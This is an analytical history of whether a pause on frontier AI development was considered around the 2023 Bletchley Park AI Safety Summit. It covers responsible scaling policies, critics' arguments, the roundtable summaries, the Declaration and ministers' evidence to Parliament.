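The critics wrote less formally, and were arguing about the whole AI safety field as much as about Bletchley. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused many people in that field of hiding their belief that all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, while endorsing scaling policies much more loudly in public. When the two discussed moratoriums with politicians, investors and researchers, they were repeatedly told that they were in a minority and that people should obviously take any acceptable way to continue scaling. They added that companies racing to build such systems used this against them.

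They objected in particular to describing scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, a description they attributed to ARC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn a similar contrast on a podcast on 6 October. According to comments under *RSPs are pauses done right*, he said he had some sympathy with people who were frightened, but that simply stopping, indefinitely or for a set period, "doesn't make much sense to me either". He also said that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

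Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, criticised the framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) by comparing it with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk. Under that standard, an organisation's options include not starting or not continuing a dangerous activity. A scaling policy addresses whether a developer will pause until its protections improve, and Campos thought this implied that a long halt to scaling was not an option. He also complained that supporters had "rushed" the idea "towards a global promotion" without enough humility.

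He wanted companies to call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that nobody could show they were sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The British government published its own version two days later and told readers that the paper was not policy that must be enacted. This met part of his request, although the government was presumably not responding to him.

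### Would a pause have been a serious option?

Scaling policies cannot have been the original reason for ministers' reluctance to support a pause. Tugendhat rejected stopping AI development in April 2023, five months before the term "scaling policy" came into use. Scully answered the open letter the same week by pointing to the white paper, so ministers already had an alternative. Scaling policies could still have helped to keep a pause off the summit agenda when the organisers were setting it in the autumn.

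The institute's own request is further evidence that a general pause was not close to the agenda. Brakel wrote to the organisers nine days before Anthropic's policy took effect and asked for audits and licences. He may have judged that Sunak would ignore a request for a moratorium. He may also have thought licences were better because a government could keep them in force for as long as it liked.

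In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) thought pause advocacy was useful for building public support, but said that governments and companies did not know how to respond to it because it did not clearly ask for any particular policy. He claimed that "nobody actually likes" the six-month proposal and that nobody was advocating it. Hubinger disclosed that he was a researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy.

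That was an exaggeration. One reader replied that he was "very much willing to defend" the letter's demand, and PauseAI's supporters were protesting in Parliament Square a week later. The remark enraged another reader, Greg Colbourn, who thought the request was perfectly clear: developers should stop building bigger AIs, and could work out later whether and how to restart.

Hubinger made a stronger point when he asked how a pause would end, because the March letter had not specified this. Aguirre replied, in a comment that Hubinger's page reproduces, that the pause should last until someone had affirmatively demonstrated that the risk was gone. This condition is clear in principle, but it leaves open what would count as a demonstration and who would judge it. The institute's proposal of 30 October supplied much of that detail, but too late for the organisers to use it.

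Leahy and Alfour, by contrast, thought a pause was politically impossible mainly because the people who favoured it kept quiet. They imagined ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy announcing that, in a sane world, all progress towards artificial general intelligence would stop, and staff and leaders at the AI companies then repeating it. On this view, a pause would have been a serious option if the experts advising governments had been franker.

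The reaction to their post gives this some support. Three days after it appeared, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that several people had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy and had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If everyone had shared his view of the risks, he would have wanted a global pause that covered larger models, the hardware for training them and important new algorithms. He thought it plausible that a pause, or a series of pauses with small advances between them, should last for decades. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who disagreed.

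At least one influential promoter of responsible scaling favoured a much longer pause than the open letter proposed. He set out this view on 27 October, too late to affect the paper the government published that day.

In a reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Christiano denied hiding his views and called the post misleading. He said he had often pointed out that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could co-ordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and he expected it to need clearer evidence of danger. Another reader thought people could honestly campaign for a second-best policy if they didn't conceal their preference, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable.

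Ministers might not have changed their minds even if experts had been completely frank. Tugendhat argued against a pause on the grounds that nobody could legislate against mathematics and that hostile countries would carry on. More experts calling for a pause would have made the idea politically harder to ignore, but would not have answered either objection.

### How far did the framework reach?

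The evidence that responsible scaling reached the organisers is much stronger. Christiano advised the Taskforce, and in September Donelan was already asking companies for such policies and predicting an agreement on them. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices* describes consulting "several parties" on the idea but does not name them. The October paper then listed the framework first among its processes and gave it the most space.

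Leahy expected it to dominate the summit as well. In Stacey and Milmo (2023), *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*, a Guardian report of 21 October, he accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He believed heads of government were about to agree a style of regulation that would let companies continue developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked. Leahy was one of about 100 people invited, so he may have heard something about the preparations, but he was also campaigning against the outcome he predicted.

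Control AI later claimed on its website, in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, that it had "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies and ensured that the summit's communiqué did not endorse them. The group also says that Sunak refused to use the term even when expressly asked about it.

This is a campaign's account of its own success, and part of it does not fit the record. On 27 October, the government published its paper, which put responsible capability scaling first. In December, Donelan told MPs that she had called on all the leading companies to adopt it "as a minimum". Ministers had not reversed their support for the policy, whatever Sunak called it. Control AI may have had more effect on the communiqué, but countries negotiated that text, and any of them could have had its own reasons for leaving out scaling policies.

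If Control AI did keep scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, as it claims, the argument that those policies displaced a pause is harder to sustain. Their absence should have left room for a pause in the summit's main statement, but Control AI does not claim that one took their place.

### Did it take the place of a pause?

A government could have promoted responsible scaling and asked for a general pause at the same time, since responsible scaling is a set of practices for a single company and a general pause is an agreement between many. The October paper listed voluntary measures for individual developers, so an international moratorium would have been out of place in it. The institute combined the two ideas on 30 October, when it borrowed Anthropic's levels and also demanded an immediate pause.

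Hubinger went further and argued that scaling policies were the best way to get a pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause has some condition in mind for ending it, and can campaign to have that condition written into the policies. Under his plan, companies would first promise to stop when a model reached certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting safety and security targets. Governments would then make the promises compulsory. Developers of the most dangerous models would eventually have to understand them well enough to rule out that the models were deceiving them, and would have to stay stopped until they could. Someone who wanted a permanent stop could press for targets that were essentially impossible to meet.

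Aguirre thought companies should not make this decision themselves. A company that pauses "until" it believes its model is safe still faces the competitive pressure that made it scale, which discourages pausing and encourages resuming quickly. He wanted developers to satisfy an outside body before they proceeded, and he did not want anyone to presume that a pause would be temporary. Hubinger also wanted binding rules eventually, so they disagreed mainly about whether voluntary promises were a good way to start. The British government's paper took the approach that worried Aguirre, leaving the decision to resume with the developer.

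Christiano offered a more modest defence in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that early policies such as Anthropic's made a pause more likely if a company could not put its protections in place quickly enough, but he did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

Supporters can also point out that the UK government's October paper went beyond the July commitments by including "being prepared to pause development or deployment". Without the scaling framework, the paper might well have contained no advice on pausing. Even Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", welcomed stated conditions for pausing as a first step towards not advancing at all.

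The critics' best reply is a political one, that a minister who can point to a conditional pause can refuse a general one without seeming indifferent to the danger. Sunak's government did something like this over two days in October, when the Guardian reported that he would not support a moratorium and his officials then advised companies to prepare to pause. But these events would have looked the same if Sunak had always opposed a moratorium and had adopted responsible scaling on its merits.

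The reasons ministers gave in public are a better test. If scaling policies had displaced a pause, a minister would probably have said that a moratorium was unnecessary because companies would stop when their tests showed danger. Tugendhat did not argue this in April, and could not have done so then. In October Sunak argued that it was too early to legislate, but he did not offer responsible scaling as an alternative to a moratorium in his speech. Leahy and Alfour reported hearing almost exactly this case against a moratorium in private, but they did not name anyone who had made it or say whether any of the politicians they met were British.

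Responsible scaling probably made it somewhat easier for the organisers to pass over a general pause. But they seem very unlikely to have taken one up otherwise, given what ministers had said in the spring and what the institute chose not to request in September.

### Second thoughts

Some readers of Hubinger's post worried that it would give policymakers too favourable an impression of scaling policies. In November 2023 David Krueger challenged Hubinger's claim that developers could reliably test what a model can do. He argued that new ways of getting more out of existing models appear unpredictably, and that a model connected to other software may be able to do far more than it can alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put the claim too strongly, but thought developers could manage the problem by restricting who used their most capable models.

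The larger doubt was whether governments would ever make the policies compulsory. Hubinger had argued that once 80% of companies committed to safety standards, regulators could easily deal with the reckless 20%. By early 2025, a commenter looking back on the post saw no likely way to reach 80% soon. Anthropic itself had still not written the requirements for the safety level after next. The commenter thought it was wrong to say that "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right", but that RSPs backed by international regulation could roughly fit that description.

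Karnofsky eventually played down the idea of a pause as well. In a later podcast, which another commenter quoted under the same post, he said such policies were never intended as a promise to pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". A reader replied with the text of Anthropic's first policy, which stated that the dangers of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. In the second version, Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold. British officials had the 2023 wording when they prepared for the summit, and anyone who read it then could reasonably have expected Anthropic to stop even if its rivals did not.

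## Was a pause on the summit's agenda, and who raised it there?

None of the government's published plans for the summit mentioned a pause, but the idea came up in at least one closed session. On 1 November 2023, participants in a roundtable on loss of control over AI discussed restricting, or even pausing, some frontier development. Officials did not record who raised this or how many people agreed. The idea does not appear in the agreements that countries and companies made at Bletchley Park, or in the government's closing statements.

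### The published plans

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* lists five objectives. The government wanted participants to

- reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action;
- agree how to keep working together on safety, including how to support national and international frameworks;
- identify measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
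- find areas for joint safety research, such as testing models and developing standards;
- show how safe development would allow people around the world to use AI for good.

The objective on individual organisations could easily include a conditional pause. A country that wanted a general pause could have proposed one under the objective on international collaboration, although there was nothing in the objectives to encourage such a proposal.

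Officials planned to focus on two kinds of risk, misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Advocates of a pause worried about both. Sunak seems to have been concerned early on too. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, citing two people with knowledge of his May 2023 meeting with AI company heads at Downing Street, reports that he surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about the risks, and invited them to the summit. This doesn't show that he considered stopping development, because he could also respond to the risks by testing models, as his government did.

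On 16 October the government published the programme for the two-day summit. The first day had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. None of the eight descriptions mentions a halt of any kind.

The session for developers was titled "What should Frontier AI developers do to scale responsibly?" Officials later changed the ending to "scale capability responsibly". The question presupposes that developers will scale. The topics were risk thresholds, risk assessments, advance commitments to mitigations, governance and "model development choices". Most of these match practices in the government's paper on safety processes, published 11 days later, but the topics don't include the paper's practice of preparing to pause. "Model development choices" is vague enough to cover a decision not to build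 a model, though few readers would have taken it that way.

A pause was not on the formal agenda, but two other sessions gave participants an opportunity to raise it. The roundtable for national policymakers was due to discuss licensing, a possible route to a government-ordered pause. The session on loss of control was due to cover tools to "monitor and prevent" it, so participants who saw a pause as such a tool could bring it up there.

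Before the summit, ministers and officials also consulted people who would not be attending. The government's summary of this engagement, last updated on 31 October, covers 24 events with businesses, academics, investors and civil society groups. It does not mention a pause or a moratorium. Some participants wanted the government to be clear about its "red lines" for deployment, while others complained that certain countries had taken a hard line that curtailed the benefits of AI. Officials included some views that only one person had expressed but warned that they could not represent every view, so somebody may well have asked for a pause at an event and been left out of the summary.

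### What the roundtables discussed

The UK government published summaries of all eight roundtables on the evening they were most useful to reporters, the day of the discussions itself.

| Roundtable | Chair | What its summary records about stopping or slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister | Nothing specific, although it calls for "global and decisive action now" |
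| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The promise of benefits is no reason to skip or rush safety testing |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | Restrictions on, or possibly a pause in, some frontier development |
| 4. Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Nothing |
| 5. Developers | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary | A debate about how far to scale |
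| 6. National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Nothing |
| 7. International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Nothing |
| 8. Scientists | Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser | "Non-removable off switches" |

According to the summary of Teo's roundtable, people can control current AI systems fairly easily because they need human prompting, generally fail at planning over time and can do little in the real world, though future models will probably improve in all three respects. The summary states that current models do not pose an existential risk, and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially evade human control. It also states that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI.

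The summary suggests that, because of that uncertainty, it "may be suitable" to do more in the near term, which might include greater restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development". People could then enjoy AI's existing benefits while researchers continued to work on safety. Governments might need "new incentives and levers" to bring this about, and its effect would depend on whether they could prevent "bad actors" from evading it.

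This suggestion is very cautious. A pause is the strongest example given of the actions that may be suitable, and it would apply only to unspecified aspects of development. The summary doesn't give a length for the pause or a condition for ending it, only that safety research would continue in the meantime.

The wording better fits a general pause that governments would enforce, or a government-ordered halt, than the conditional pause in the government's October paper. It does not mention thresholds or missing mitigations, and the concern about bad actors makes little sense for a promise that one company makes about its own models. It is therefore closer to what the open letter demanded in March than to responsible capability scaling, although the letter was much more specific about which training should stop.

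In April, Tugendhat had cited the same worry about rivals as a reason not to stop AI development. At Bletchley, the response to this worry was that a pause could work if governments found a way to make everyone comply, though nobody appears to have settled how they might do that.

Donelan's roundtable discussed a related question. According to its summary, people were still debating how far developers should try to scale, and whether scaling was "inevitable" anyway. The participants agreed only that the world must prepare for the risks. Although the session's title implied that developers would scale, at least some participants questioned how far they should. They may not have wanted a pause, since someone could favour slower growth, or research into different kinds of AI, without asking any company to stop training.

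The same summary describes companies' safety policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. It adds that the policies needed to develop further and be in place within months. This is relevant to the complaint that responsible scaling displaced stronger measures, because participants treated scaling policies as a minimum even in a session about them, chaired by the minister who had promoted them.

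In McLean's roundtable, scientists discussed AI off switches that nobody could remove. They also wanted the companies selling AI to be responsible for proving it safe. An off switch stops a running system, but it would not prevent a developer from training a more dangerous one. The scientists did not want research to stop, either. They thought current models were "not the answer" and that the world needed better ones, with safety designed in from the start.

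### What the summaries can prove

Officials went over the summaries with the chairs, so Teo could have objected to the line about a pause. That makes it unlikely that officials misunderstood the conversation or added the idea themselves. Two of the six points from her session concern restrictions and how to enforce them, so the pause probably got more than a passing remark. But one persistent speaker might have been enough to get it into the summary.

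The summaries do not attribute remarks to speakers, list who sat at which table or report any votes, so "It may be suitable" could describe a view that most of the room shared or one that most people merely tolerated. The line does not commit Britain, which published it only as host, or Singapore, since Teo was reporting a discussion.

The lack of any mention of a pause in the other summaries is even weaker evidence. The national policymakers' session was supposed to cover licensing, but its summary does not mention it. Either the participants never got to it or officials left it out. The same could have happened to a pause in any of the seven other roundtables.

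### Who might have raised it?

Several people connected with the summit had already supported some kind of halt, among them Elon Musk, Ian Hogarth, Connor Leahy, Yoshua Bengio and the staff of the Future of Life Institute. Any of them might have raised the idea in Teo's session, but so might a minister, an academic or someone who wanted to argue against it.

These people's public statements that week do not settle the matter. Bengio told the German broadcaster DW that companies should have to prove their models safe before being allowed to build them (*AI*, 2023). That rule would go further than the roundtable's tentative wording, because a developer without proof could not start training. Musk called AI one of the biggest dangers to humanity, but he also spoke of a concern that governments could "jump the gun on rules before knowing what to do", which makes him a less likely advocate of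 a government-enforced pause.

Hogarth described the summit as "a moment to pause and shape" the course of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review*. He had been talking about how quickly computing power was growing, and said he was personally worried that progress would outstrip society's ability to protect itself. He had called for slowing the race in April, and these remarks reflect some of the same concern. But he also called the summit a "brief moment of reflection", so he was asking people to stop and think for two days rather than asking companies to stop training.

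Reporters could not attend the roundtables, so they relied on the summaries and on participants' accounts. DW, citing a British government statement, wrote that participants in closed sessions had discussed whether to pause development of next-generation frontier models. DIGITIMES published an almost identical sentence, so both probably took it from the same news agency. Neither article is independent confirmation that a pause came up.

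The sentence also broadened the government's published wording, from "some aspects of frontier AI development" to the development of next-generation models as a whole. It combined the idea with a warning about existential threats to democracy and human rights, which came from Schaake's roundtable on society. A reader could easily have thought that delegates had spent the day debating a moratorium.

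Participants who described the sessions emphasised issues other than a pause. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters that companies had presented their safety policies and that many people in the room did not think them good enough. She compared the companies to schoolchildren marking their own homework and wanted governments to regulate "as fast as we can". She said the companies wanted more time to test their models before regulation arrived but did not want to delay putting them on the market. She found this worrying, but Computer Weekly does not report her calling for a pause.

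Poppy Gustafsson, chief executive of the cyber security company Darktrace, found the meetings more "measured" than she had expected, according to LBC's *AI Safety Summit discussions not focused on killer robots, says Darktrace boss* (2023). She had worried that participants would spend too much time on hypothetical future risks.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalls "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the problem was. Some participants feared that AI could wipe out humanity, while others, including a strong delegation from Meta, were much more optimistic. Martin placed himself in a middle group that saw a series of separate and manageable security problems.

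Martin does not mention a pause, but his account helps to explain why participants were unlikely to agree on one. People may accept a delay with serious drawbacks if they think it could prevent extinction, but those who find that danger implausible see only the drawbacks. Martin thought that world leaders would eventually have to decide whether to make existential risk the central focus of policy, and that Bletchley "was not yet that moment". His worry that exaggerating remote threats would take effort away from present ones may have influenced what he reported.

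The people most openly asking for a pause were outside the summit, where a small group from PauseAI stood with banners at the front gate of Bletchley Park. One of them, Gideon Futerman, told TIME that a pause was "not just necessary, but it is also achievable". By the end of that day, the government had published a summary that included a pause as at least a possibility.

### The Declaration came first

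The Bletchley Declaration, the summit's best-known document, was settled before the roundtables started, so it could not have included the suggestion from Teo's session. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan told delegates on the first morning that their countries had already agreed the Declaration and that it had come out that day. The absence of a pause from the Declaration therefore does not show that countries heard the idea at the roundtable and rejected it.

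*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) shows that the weeks of negotiation before the summit had not produced an agreement to pause. In it, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. They did not ask any developer to pause or specify when one should.

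The countries did not mention responsible capability scaling either, which confirms that part of Control AI's account. They promised to study the risks, build policies suited to their own circumstances and support research. They also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which a government opposed to a moratorium could have quoted in support of its position.

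Donelan presented the Declaration as a starting point. She told delegates that they "must not remain comfortable with this Overton window", meaning the range of policies currently considered acceptable, and asked them to push its boundaries. She also praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that governments could act together quickly and change how private companies behave. The treaty restricts and phases out harmful chemicals, which makes it a strong precedent for a pause, but Donelan did not propose similar limits for AI. Still, delegates who went from her speech into a session on loss of control had some reason to think that bold suggestions were welcome.

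### What the closing documents kept

The UK government's overall account of the summit, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), came out a day later. Donelan had told delegates that their discussions would set its tone. Despite the roundtable's suggestion, a pause is not among the eight topics the summary lists under "more ambitious policies", which participants agreed to return to at later summits.

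The item closest to a pause was a proposal that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until it is proven safe. This could apply to current models, or only to models that reach certain levels of capability. A model would have to pass through "gates" before its developer could deploy it. This would be a government-ordered halt with a condition for ending it, and would go well beyond the October paper, which only required developers to inform the authorities. But it would halt only the model's release, and the developer could keep training.

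Another suggestion was that governments should test models early in training runs. Officials who found something alarming would then know in time to stop the run, although the summary does not mention giving them the power to do so. Participants also discussed new tools for forecasting a model's capabilities before training. Good forecasts would make it possible to refuse a run before it began.

Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Another suggestion was that AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". The rest of the list covers accidents, open-source models, election interference and fair access to the benefits of AI.

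Officials did not explain why they left the pause out of the summary. They may have thought the roundtable's wording too tentative, or found that nobody repeated the idea on the second day. They may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to it a week after Sunak had reportedly ruled out a moratorium. They kept other demanding proposals, including the presumption that a model is dangerous, so they were not removing everything that companies might dislike. The summary refers readers to the day-one documents, which include the line about a pause.

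On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met nine AI developers to discuss testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognised that developers and governments should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. They did not say what should happen if a model failed, so a developer could let a government test its model, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaching the statement.

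China did not take part in that session, the one that brought government leaders and the main Western companies together, so a worldwide pause could not have been agreed there. Chinese ministers joined the separate discussion among all 28 countries, which Donelan chaired. The UK government's published summaries of three further roundtables from the second day, on priorities for the next five years, future collaboration and the opportunities of AI, do not mention a pause.

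Parliament received an even shorter list of ideas. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a written statement of 9 November, Scully (2023) reported the Declaration, the testing agreement, the new AI Safety Institute and a scientific report that Bengio would lead. He went through the summit's objectives one by one without mentioning a pause, gates before deployment or testing early in training, which were stronger measures that some participants had suggested.

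### Clifford's evidence to MPs

MPs could have asked about this on 8 November, when Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in the negotiations, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee alongside Emran Mian, the technology department's director general for digital technologies. None of the 103 numbered questions in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) is about pausing AI development, although the summary of Teo's roundtable had been public for a week. The word "pause" occurs only once, when Mian said that relying solely on companies to test their own models gave officials "some pause for thought".

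Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked which points in the communiqué or the roundtables had been hardest to agree. Clifford began by declining to discuss the content of the negotiations or what individuals had said in closed sessions. He then described three areas in which big questions remained:

- **Open-source models.** Supporters value their transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents fear that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release.
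- **The meaning of "safety".** Countries disagreed about whether it should include bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects as well as catastrophic risks.
- **"AI takers and AI makers".** Only a few companies, in the United States, London and China, could afford to train the largest models, and other countries wanted to know where that left them.

Clifford did not say so, but a pause might have made the last disagreement worse, because countries without leading AI companies could have seen it as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage.

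His answer is fairly good evidence that a moratorium was not one of the main disputes. If countries had spent days arguing over it, he would have struggled to answer Clark's question without mentioning it. But he had ruled out discussing the negotiations and was choosing themes he could talk about in public. A proposal that one country made and quickly withdrew would not have been among the hardest points anyway.

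Clifford told MPs why Britain had held the summit. He said that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had received between 10 and 100 times that investment. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. Hogarth had started from a very similar forecast in April and concluded that governments should slow the race, whereas Clifford concluded that they should test the models before release. Clifford spoke of preparing for the models' arrival and did not raise the possibility of preventing it.

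Clifford recognised that voluntary delay was becoming harder. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, when it had no serious competitor. By November 2023 it had several, and Clifford expected very strong commercial pressure to release the next version early. He told the MPs that consumers have to wait for a model while its developer tests it. The same reasoning could support compulsory delay, because a rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of releasing first. Clifford used it to argue for state testing, under an agreement that he admitted the companies could in theory "walk away from" the next day.

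The organisers' ambitions had also been modest. Clifford said that, in the summer, they would probably have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China, and it created no formal obligations. A moratorium would have needed specific limits, a way to check compliance and the co-operation of rivals, all within the ten weeks that Clifford spent in the department, so it seems very unlikely to have been one of the organisers' goals. Clifford refused to discuss the negotiations, so it remains unclear whether another country suggested a moratorium during the drafting. Early drafts of the Declaration, or a frank account from a negotiator, could settle this.
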